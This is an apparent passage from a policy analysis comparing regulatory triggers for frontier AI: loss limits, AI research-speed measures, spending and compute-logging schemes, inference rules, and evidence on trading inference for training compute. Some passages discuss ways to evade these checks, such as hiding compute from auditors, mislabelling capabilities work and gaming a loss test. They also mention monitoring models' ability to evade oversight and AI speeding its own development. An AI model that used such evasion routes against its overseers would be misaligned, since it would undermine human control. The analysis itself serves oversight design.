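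Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first, according to oaoage's Japanese summary *Anthropic の研究* (2026), is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The evidence uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's because Anthropic built AECI mostly from internal benchmarks.

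| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gain of the same kind, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal losses.

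Under a loss limit, the developer measures loss at the end of pretraining, so reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on filtered answers come too late to affect it. Long inference and evolved scaffolds don't affect it either, because they don't change the weights. Nor does step-by-step reasoning reduce a model's perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Search can lower the loss only if its results go into pretraining, for example as generated code that helps the model predict other code. A loss limit wouldn't cover any other use of search, including large reinforcement-learning runs that a compute threshold could count.

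Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could manipulate the number through their training methods or the format of the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so one such token in the test would make the average loss infinite, and the model would be permitted under any limit. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude, but subtler changes, such as training for a different objective, could be hard to classify.

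The third drawback is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the delay to find better ways to train models. If the limit later rose, or a company broke it, those improvements could produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Larsen and colleagues share this concern, and they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still support the limit because it would provide more time and could become part of a wider agreement.

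The delay from capping the loss depends on how fast models improve at a fixed loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this rate from 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model and fitted a straight-line formula that predicts the ECI score from the loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. On these figures, capping the loss would at most slow progress to about half its current speed, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent of that speed.

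Ivanov doubts that the result will carry over to the leading companies. The estimate also comes from a period with no cap, and if pretraining were frozen, companies would move staff and compute to everything else. The 6.9 points include gains from reinforcement learning, distillation, longer reasoning and any other improvement made after pretraining, so they don't isolate the effect of search.

Pachocki had acknowledged that his measure leaves out advances outside pretraining, and he proposed using it with others, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to rely on loss. Kaplan wants to track overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would share data with OpenAI and other developers and keep working with outside evaluators who audit the companies. He concedes that the evidence for this is preliminary and that no firm science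 of alignment exists yet.

### The speed of AI research as a trigger

Capability tests describe the current model, while a measure of research speed gives some idea of how soon the next one will surpass it. Such a measure could also reflect companies' internal searches, such as automated experiments and rounds of self-generated data, regardless of how much compute they use. OpenAI's blueprint asks CAISI to urgently prioritize developing measures of recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development), and acknowledges that policymakers have no reliable ones.

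Anthropic has already tried to use such a trigger on itself. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up research substantially but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said that more than two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

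METR then published its own estimate in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks interviewing around fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

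Even a perfect measure of progress would not show what caused it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Applying the same share to the ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. It would therefore be unclear whether a law that applied once AI had doubled the pace of progress covered Anthropic, even with far better access than regulators usually get.

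Staff surveys take less work but give weaker evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of how employees used the model gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about a later survey, including what employees were asked and how long they spent answering.

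A regulator could still use research speed as a warning that prompts closer inspection, since a warning needs less precision than a legal threshold of exactly two. It would work only for companies that give inspectors access, and it would reveal nothing about a customer who runs a long search with a small model.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain why Anthropic's models were improving faster. The causes therefore wouldn't show up in a training-compute total. Outsiders can't tell how much of the speedup came from search and how much from more efficient training, because Anthropic's redactions included METR's estimates of algorithmic progress.

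## The case for triggers based on the developer or on all its compute

Compute totals and capability scores describe a model, so a regulator who uses them must first decide what counts as part of that model. Lawmakers could instead regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, track everything those companies do with their chips, or write rules for running models after training.

### Research spending as a trigger

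Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a replacement for compute thresholds, which Ball had earlier criticized. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer sample wording for a law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks would count. The amount is illustrative, and they also suggest counting only spending on compute, or combining a spending test with a compute threshold. Ball has since worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and at OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

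A billion dollars is a high threshold. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, at about $70 million. A billion dollars would therefore buy the compute for about fourteen training runs of that size, although staff and experiments would take up much of a real budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

Much of the argument for a spending trigger concerns questions that it avoids. Suppose a company uses a model above the training-compute threshold to discover a more efficient architecture, then uses that architecture to train a new model with compute below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the new model inherits the old one's legal status, whether it matters that people made half of the discovery, and what happens when the new model discovers an architecture of its own. Different states could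 decide differently. Under a spending trigger, the company has the same duties whatever they decide.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drugmaker's later actions don't usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. Search makes the comparison with banking more apt, because a provider can make a released model more capable by improving its scaffold or letting it reason for longer.

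A company-wide rule also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any model or system they are training, storing or offering. Between reports, companies could also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capabilities. These duties would cover all three kinds of search inside a large company, including a population of agents built on a small model. SB 53's compute total may leave out such a population.

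Some legislators have proposed triggers based on the developer. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It would apply to a developer that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, including at least $5 million on one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. California legislators instead narrowed SB 53 by raising its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

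A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Deciding what to count is harder. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, note that nobody has settled whether the cost of training a model should include salaries and experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for this accounting, intended to limit gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risks. For example, if safety testing counted towards the total, a company just below $1 billion would have a reason to cut it.

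As chips get cheaper, companies below a fixed spending threshold can buy more compute without being covered, whereas a fixed compute threshold would cover more companies. Erben and colleagues estimate that the price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so in five years a company just below the spending threshold could buy about 4.5 times as much compute as today.

### Small developers and users of downloaded models

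The most serious objection is that dangerous abilities may not stay with the companies that spend the most. The example model from the first section, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, costs about $6.3 million in compute. A company with a research budget of $50 million could train it and publish its weights while staying far below the sample law's threshold. Someone who isn't a developer could then download the weights and make a million attempts at one problem for about $1,400.

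Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous capabilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they don't have a very good answer. Strict rules on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly by using frontier models for defence. They would still regulate the largest developers, because the most advanced models would pose risks of their own.

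The sample law could also miss companies that mainly run models. A firm that spends $300 million on research and $2 billion on inference for customers would fall outside it, even if many customers ran long searches. A trigger based on all compute spending would cover the firm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid triggers would cover some smaller developers. A law could apply to any company that has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, and regulate everything risky that the company does. If the law applied to companies that met either a compute test or a spending test, it would cover a small company with one large model. Anthropic's framework requires a developer to meet both a compute test and a financial test, so it covers fewer companies than either test would alone.

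### Logging all of a company's compute

A company could also report how it uses all its chips, across all models. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe such a scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They want to slow research at the leading companies by limiting the share of compute used to make models more capable. Outsiders would first need a reliable account of how the companies use their compute.

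1. The company logs every workload in hours of chip time, with the user, the type of chip and the time. For inference, it also records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It keeps a transcript unless the customer's data is subject to a no-retention agreement.
2. Staff convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. People and AI classifiers then sort the workloads by whether they help to make models more capable, and staff estimate how much compute was idle.
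3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It includes its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Because the published report has to describe the audit, much of this work would have to happen before publication.

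In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent to serve customers. Classifiers that check for misuse and other research take 4 per cent each, and 7 per cent is idle. The remaining 2 per cent also serves customers, but the company trains on the results, so it counts towards the capabilities share, bringing that to 66 per cent. In a second example, set after a slowdown, the company uses 20 per cent for capabilities and 51 per cent for customers. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They published the scheme quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

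Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under significant adversarial pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed design, and the error might be larger in practice. Even 6 per cent of a large company's compute is large compared with the thresholds in current laws. A million A100 chips running at full speed for a year perform about 10^28 FLOP, and 6 per cent of that is 6 × 10^26, enough for 60 training runs at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The scheme could therefore verify that a company had moved most of its compute away from research, but not that it had trained no new model above the EU's threshold.

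In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) explains that the auditor must check that the compute it can see is allocated as reported and that the company isn't hiding additional compute. Dean and Larsen worry especially about compute that a company uses outside its own systems and capabilities research that it labels as something else.

The scheme handles search inside a company better than the current laws do, because no one has to decide which model the compute belongs to. Generating and filtering training data both count as capabilities work, even if the company rejects most of the samples. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning count as internal inference, which goes towards the capabilities share if it helps to produce a more capable model. A company that evolved a population of agents would probably have to count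 that compute too, because the definition includes experiments to improve algorithms and any inference that supports them.

A customer's week-long search counts as serving customers, which the scheme encourages. An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), would have required companies to devote a minimum share of their compute, for example 70 per cent, to outside users. The think tank IFP has also proposed shifting resources towards inference and new applications once automated AI research passes a risk threshold. If the main danger is AI speeding up its own development, these proposals move compute to safer uses. But they could increase the danger from users who search for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Customers could also do AI research whose results get back to the company, and Lifland thinks auditors would have to look for this.

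Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, would rather block companies from using their newest models internally. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider a compute cap about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine it with a delay on internal use. A cap limits how much a company can search but lets it use its newest model, while a nine-month delay allows any amount of search with an older one.

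A legislature could use the totals in Dean and Larsen's disclosures as a trigger, although the disclosures themselves don't determine which companies a law covers. Suppose a law covered any developer that used more than 10^26 FLOP a year on capabilities work. One company might train ten models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, use a total of 3 × 10^25 to generate training data, and use 4 × 10^25 to evolve agents. Its total would be 1.1 × 10^26, so the law would cover it. If the company divided the generated data equally among the ten models, each would total 7 × 10^24 under the EU's rules and stay below the EU's 10^25 threshold, unless the Commission also counted the search for better agents.

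### Checking what companies declare

Every trigger based on compute depends on numbers that currently come from the developers. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found no independent technical way to check these numbers in the EU, the United States or the UK.

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check a declared training run by comparing a compute estimate based on the hardware with one based on the model's parameters and training data, and perhaps with a third based on energy use. The hardware and parameter estimates can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a more than tenfold gap as evidence of a breach. This test is far coarser than the 30 per cent accuracy that the Commission asks for. Cloud companies could supply independent figures, but these companies may belong to the same group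 as the developer. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would need other governments' help.

Finding an undeclared run means finding the chips it uses. Erben and colleagues discuss identity checks for large cloud customers, a map of major computing clusters, satellite images and protection for whistleblowers. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster could perform 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours at full speed. But the million-attempt search takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which eight A100 chips at full speed could perform in about nine days. A cloud company could recognise a large training run partly by the fast connections between its chips, but the search doesn't need these because its attempts are independent.

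Another method is to estimate from a model's performance how much compute went into it. Search makes this less reliable, because a small model that improved through self-generated data could look like the product of an undeclared training run. A regulator might still treat a mismatch between estimated and declared compute as a reason to look more closely.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives some support for this. Kimpson measured the current drawn by a GPU, the chip used for most AI work, during 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A detector that had learned only from idling and inference data flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including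 training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, the detector found all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held across 10,000 chips, each with its own detector, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. The detector also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while making that recording, the detector can miss later training with no sign that anything is wrong.

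Kimpson's method is designed for an agreement that prohibits training and permits inference, so a long search on a fixed model would count as permitted work. During reinforcement learning, the detector might flag the weight updates but classify the model's attempts as ordinary inference. Chips that count their own operations could measure both, but Ansari says such metering still needs research. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and wide deployment another 4 years.

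### Rules for inference

Erben and colleagues exclude inference scaling after release from the training total because they expect downstream companies to do it. They would count search that a developer builds into training. This division is clear in principle, but many developers also run their own models for customers and decide how long those models may reason. A rule on inference could apply to such developers without counting that compute as training.

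Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, is the most detailed survey of possible rules. It lists twenty mechanisms for monitoring what models do, verifying claims about them or enforcing limits, and scores each only on whether the technology exists. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. A mechanism can score well even if no one has shown that it works as regulation. A second rater checked seven of the scores, agreed with five and differed by one point on the other two.

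The results are less encouraging when someone tries to cheat. Ansari considers developers, companies that run models, ordinary users and people who modify models, each at three levels of capability. A user can spread requests over many accounts, and a company can lie about which model it is running. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a company with the resources of a state. Fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model, although controls on the platform that runs it may survive. The ratings come from large commercial providers, so they are a poor guide to searches on a user's own hardware.

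In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes a fairly simple rule that would make providers declare the maximum reasoning budget per call and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This would stop a company from testing a model with little reasoning and then selling it with more. But the author notes that an agent can make hundreds of calls on a single task. Under a declared limit of 100,000 tokens per call, a customer could still generate a billion tokens with 10,000 calls. For models that anyone can download, the proposal relies on a statement in the model's documentation, which doesn't limit what users do.

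A legislature could instead count all the compute that people use to run a model, but the total depends on events the developer can't foresee. If customers generated 10^12 tokens with the example model, training and inference would total 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model became popular and they generated 10^14 tokens, the total would be 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would be the same in both cases, and the additional compute could all have gone to short answers to simple questions.

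Many searches also use more than one model. Suppose a customer uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to propose solutions with one company's model and the same amount to check them with another company's model. If each company reports only its own share, neither sees the size of the whole search. If both report all of it, the regulator counts the same compute twice. The customer knows the total but may be using an agent service that switches models automatically, or running one model on private hardware. Limits on accounts would be easier to apply than limits on models, though a customer could divide the work among several providers.

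### Six triggers under California's criteria

The criteria for the annual review of SB 53 also help in comparing these triggers. *California Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, how simple it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department can only advise the legislature. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

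The table compares the main alternatives on these criteria, then shows how well each trigger covers the three routes from search to capability. Developer size means research spending, and total compute means all of a company's compute, sorted by purpose.

| Trigger | Early? | Simple? | Verifiable by outsiders? | Long inference on one task | Self-generated data | Population-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
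| Training compute | Usually | Fairly | Partly | No | Partly | Models partly, agents rarely |
| Capability | No | No | Yes, with access | Up to the tested budget | Yes | Yes, if testers use the result |
| Pretraining loss | Forecast only | Fairly | Yes, with access and shared text | No | Only if used in pretraining | Rarely |
| Developer size | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Inside large firms | Inside large firms | Inside large firms |
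| Total compute | Partly | No | Partly | Recorded, but not restricted for customers | Inside covered firms | Inside covered firms |
| Inference compute | No | No | On cloud services | On cloud services, if large | Generation only | On cloud services, if large |

A model's training compute can usually be determined early because developers plan large runs. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify regulators once they commit resources to pretraining, a few days to two weeks before it starts. Three to twelve months ahead, developers know only roughly how large the model will be. A company that trains its model continuously, or adds a large round of reinforcement learning later, may never have a clear moment of commitment.

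The ratings for developer size are more open to dispute. Companies plan their budgets in advance and auditors can examine their accounts, but ordinary accounts don't necessarily separate work on general-purpose models from other research. California's existing revenue test is simpler, although a company can spend billions on research before it earns much. A spending trigger places a company under supervision but doesn't itself detect search, so whether anyone notices a dangerous search depends on the duties that follow.

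Total compute is rated "partly" for early determination because a company knows how many chips it will have but may change how it uses them. Its rating for simplicity could improve if companies built the logging systems for their own use. For inference compute, "generation only" means that a rule could cover a model's writing of training data but not the training itself. A rule limited to customers' requests would cover neither.

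Long inference is hardest to cover when a small company releases the example model's weights and someone else runs the search on their own eight chips. The model is below both training-compute thresholds, its developer is too small for a spending trigger, and no cloud provider can observe the search. Only a capability trigger could apply, and only if testers had allowed for a million attempts at each task before release. For a hundred tasks, that would cost about $140,000 at Heim and Koessler's price for compute. A small developer could afford the test, but none of the other five triggers would have given anyone a reason to ask for it.

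## How far inference compute can replace training compute

The danger from such a search depends on how much training compute it can replace. Both sides in the dispute over thresholds use roughly the same rate to convert inference compute into equivalent training compute, but they disagree about how far that rate holds. Experiments since 2021 have partly answered how far it does.

### How extra inference compute helps

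The simplest way to use more compute on a problem is to let the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps, checks them and goes back when one fails, which raises its chance of success in a single attempt. A model can also revise a finished answer, though this sometimes makes the answer worse. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its solutions to competition maths problems. When the model kept revising, it turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones, so they used a verifier or a majority vote to choose among all the versions.

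Repeated sampling leaves the chance of success per attempt unchanged and adds attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives:

- chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 give 99 per cent. If p is zero, the chance is zero however many attempts the model makes.

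A model's average success rate can be above zero even when p is zero on some tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts on half of a set of tasks and can't solve the other half at all. Its average is 1 per cent, the same as that of a model that succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts on every task, but a search that uses it can solve at most half the tasks, however many attempts it makes.

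| Attempts per task | Solved if p = 0.01 on every task | Solved if p = 0.02 on half and 0 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that using an average p in the formula usually overstates the benefit of repeated sampling and never understates it. They instead model how p varies from question to question.

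Tree search uses a verifier on each step as well as on the final answer. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,024 tries, so sampling complete attempts takes about 10,240 steps on average. If a verifier can recognise a correct step, the search can keep it and retry only the failed steps, which takes about two tries per step, or 20 in all.

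Real step verifiers are much less reliable. Snell and colleagues first trained one on a public data set of labelled solutions, most of them written by a different model, and found that even picking the highest-scoring of several answers exploited its mistakes. To train a better one, they had their own model finish each partial solution many times and scored the latest step by how often the final answer was correct.

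### Recognising a correct answer

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured separately how often a model produces a correct answer and how often a program can pick it out. On 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, they gave Llama 3 8B repeated attempts at each problem. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt, which they call "coverage", rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. Without the answer key, a program has to choose the most common answer, choose the one that a reward model scores highest, or combine the two methods. Over the same range, the method that improved the most went from choosing correct answers on 40.5 per cent of the problems to only 41.4 per cent.

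An imperfect verifier is enough to cause a plateau like this. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. If the model is right in 10 per cent of its attempts, about 92 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right once in 10,000 attempts, only about 1 per cent are, so harder tasks need a more accurate verifier. More attempts can't improve that share, because they add correct and incorrect accepted answers in the same proportion.

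The dangers a search could produce depend partly on how easily its candidates can be tested. Someone looking for a software exploit can run each candidate against a copy of the target, which is a quick and fairly reliable test. A laboratory procedure may take weeks to check, and each failure uses up money and materials.

Ordinary software tests are less reliable verifiers than proof checkers, which are close to perfect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source projects, had tests that could give different results for the same solution. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

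Coverage can also overstate ability, because it counts lucky guesses. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right option 94 per cent of the time. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama 3 8B's successful solutions to primary-school maths problems and found valid reasoning in over 90 per cent. They didn't check Pythia-160M, a far weaker model, and guesswork may well account for some of the rise in its coverage on MATH from 0.27 per cent with one attempt to 57 per cent with 10,000.

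### Experiments from 2021 to 2024

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training compute trades off against compute during play in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a self-play method closely related to AlphaGo Zero's, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. On the largest board, 9 × 9, Jones varied the search during play from 1 to 512 nodes. Ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the compute during play. But for any one snapshot, playing strength followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off as the search grew. The largest training run took about 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold, and Hex has exact rules and a clear winner.

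In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of how far each technique can trade one for the other. The estimates are converted here from powers of ten.

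| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times |
| Tree search in games | 40 times | 40 times |
| Pruning (removing less useful parameters) | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Repeated sampling with expensive checking | 10 times | 28 times |
| Repeated sampling with cheap checking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

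Villalobos and Atkinson didn't expect many economically important tasks to allow cheap checking, but they named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

Most of the rates in the policy debate come from these two studies. Ord cites both for the range behind his rule of thumb, Pistillo and Villalobos rely on the 2023 study, and Ruiloba Portilla uses it to check a newer estimate. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Pistillo and Villalobos's upper figure of 10,000 times for mathematics and coding is higher than any in the table.

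Snell and colleagues tested the exchange directly by comparing a small model that used search with a model about 14 times as large that answered once. They trained neither for longer than the other, and they gave both the same total compute for training and expected use. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can multiply its inference compute by:

- M + 3 × (training tokens / generated tokens) × (M − 1)

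The 3 is there because training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one. If a developer expects to generate 0.16 tokens for every training token, the small model can use about 258 times its normal inference compute. At 0.79 tokens it can use 63 times its normal inference compute, and at 22 tokens only 16 times.

Five hundred MATH questions were sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the small model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. With search, the small model generally did better than a larger model on the easier questions, and sometimes on fairly hard ones if the model was not expected to be used much. Search helped very little on the hardest questions. Matching the method to the difficulty also used up to three-quarters less compute than picking the best of many independent answers.

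The low-use case is the most relevant to thresholds, because someone who downloads a model for one search pays nothing for its training. Such a person could easily afford 258 times the normal compute, since 258 answers of 10,000 tokens from the example model would cost about 36 cents at Heim and Koessler's price.

Some details of the experiment favour search. Snell and colleagues specially trained the small model to revise and verify solutions, and they didn't count the compute used to estimate how hard each question was. They also compared the small model with one that had more parameters but no more training data. A developer who spread 14 times the training compute over both parameters and data would probably have built a stronger model.

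Brown and colleagues provide the clearest early result for programming. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250, when the record for a single attempt was 43 per cent. Repeated attempts could also solve more problems for less money than one attempt with a stronger model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole set and solved 29.6 per cent. One attempt per problem cost $39 with GPT-4o and solved 24 per cent, and cost $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 26.7 per cent.

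"Large Language Monkeys" tested two sizes of Llama 3, and its results suggest roughly how much inference compute can replace training compute. If Meta trained the 8B and 70B models on the same amount of data, the 70B model took about nine times as much training compute. Each of its attempts at a problem also takes about nine times as much inference compute. With equal inference compute, the 8B model solved a larger share of problems at least once on two sets of maths word problems and one of formal proofs, so it needed fewer than nine times as many attempts to match the 70B model. On competitive programming, the 70B model almost always did better for the same inference compute.

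Coverage curves for models from the same family also tended to have the same shape, shifted sideways. A weaker model would then need a fixed multiple of the stronger one's attempts to reach the same coverage, which would be a stable rate of exchange. But the whole Pythia family, up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts at each, so nobody could have measured a rate of exchange there. p may still have been above zero, since a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt on a given problem would fail 10,000 times in a row 37 per cent of the time.

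ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model solved 75.7 per cent of 100 unpublished visual puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle. With 1,024 samples and about 172 times the compute, it solved 87.5 per cent, roughly halving the failures. Based on ARC Prize's token counts, each sample used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones.

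Even with the larger budget, the model failed to solve about 9 per cent of the puzzles in a separate public set. ARC Prize puts the cost per unpublished puzzle at $26 with the smaller budget and $4,560 with the larger, compared with about $5 to pay a person. OpenAI had trained this version on 75 per cent of ARC's public training puzzles, so the result doesn't show how well search alone would do on an unfamiliar kind of task.

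### Results from 2025 and 2026

In later experiments in mathematics, inference compute replaced even more training compute. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model using search guided by a step verifier beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. A 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2024. The best search method depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Part of such a system's ability comes from the verifier, which is a reward model, and the EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models from the total.

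Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared search methods more broadly in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generating more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters on four sets of reasoning problems. No search method was best in every case, but for a given type of model, the best available method did better as inference compute increased. An evaluator who tries only one method could therefore mistake the point where that method stops improving for the limit of the model.

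Longer reasoning isn't always a good use of compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares models trained on ordinary instructions with models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters matched a reasoning model with 3 billion while using a fifth of its training compute. The reasoning models' answers to these questions were also 10 to 15 times as long. Reasoning models did better on open-ended tasks, where their results were close to, and sometimes equal to, the best for their compute.

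A model can also use more compute on each token. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) studies a model of 0.8 billion parameters that runs each token through some of its layers more than once. After further training on 5 billion tokens, it matched an otherwise identical model without the loop that was trained on 1.18 times as many. The loop raised training compute by about 16 per cent, or 25 per cent by a simple count of layers, so the saving in training tokens came close to offsetting the increase. It did not offset the extra compute that the looped model uses on every token it generates afterwards.

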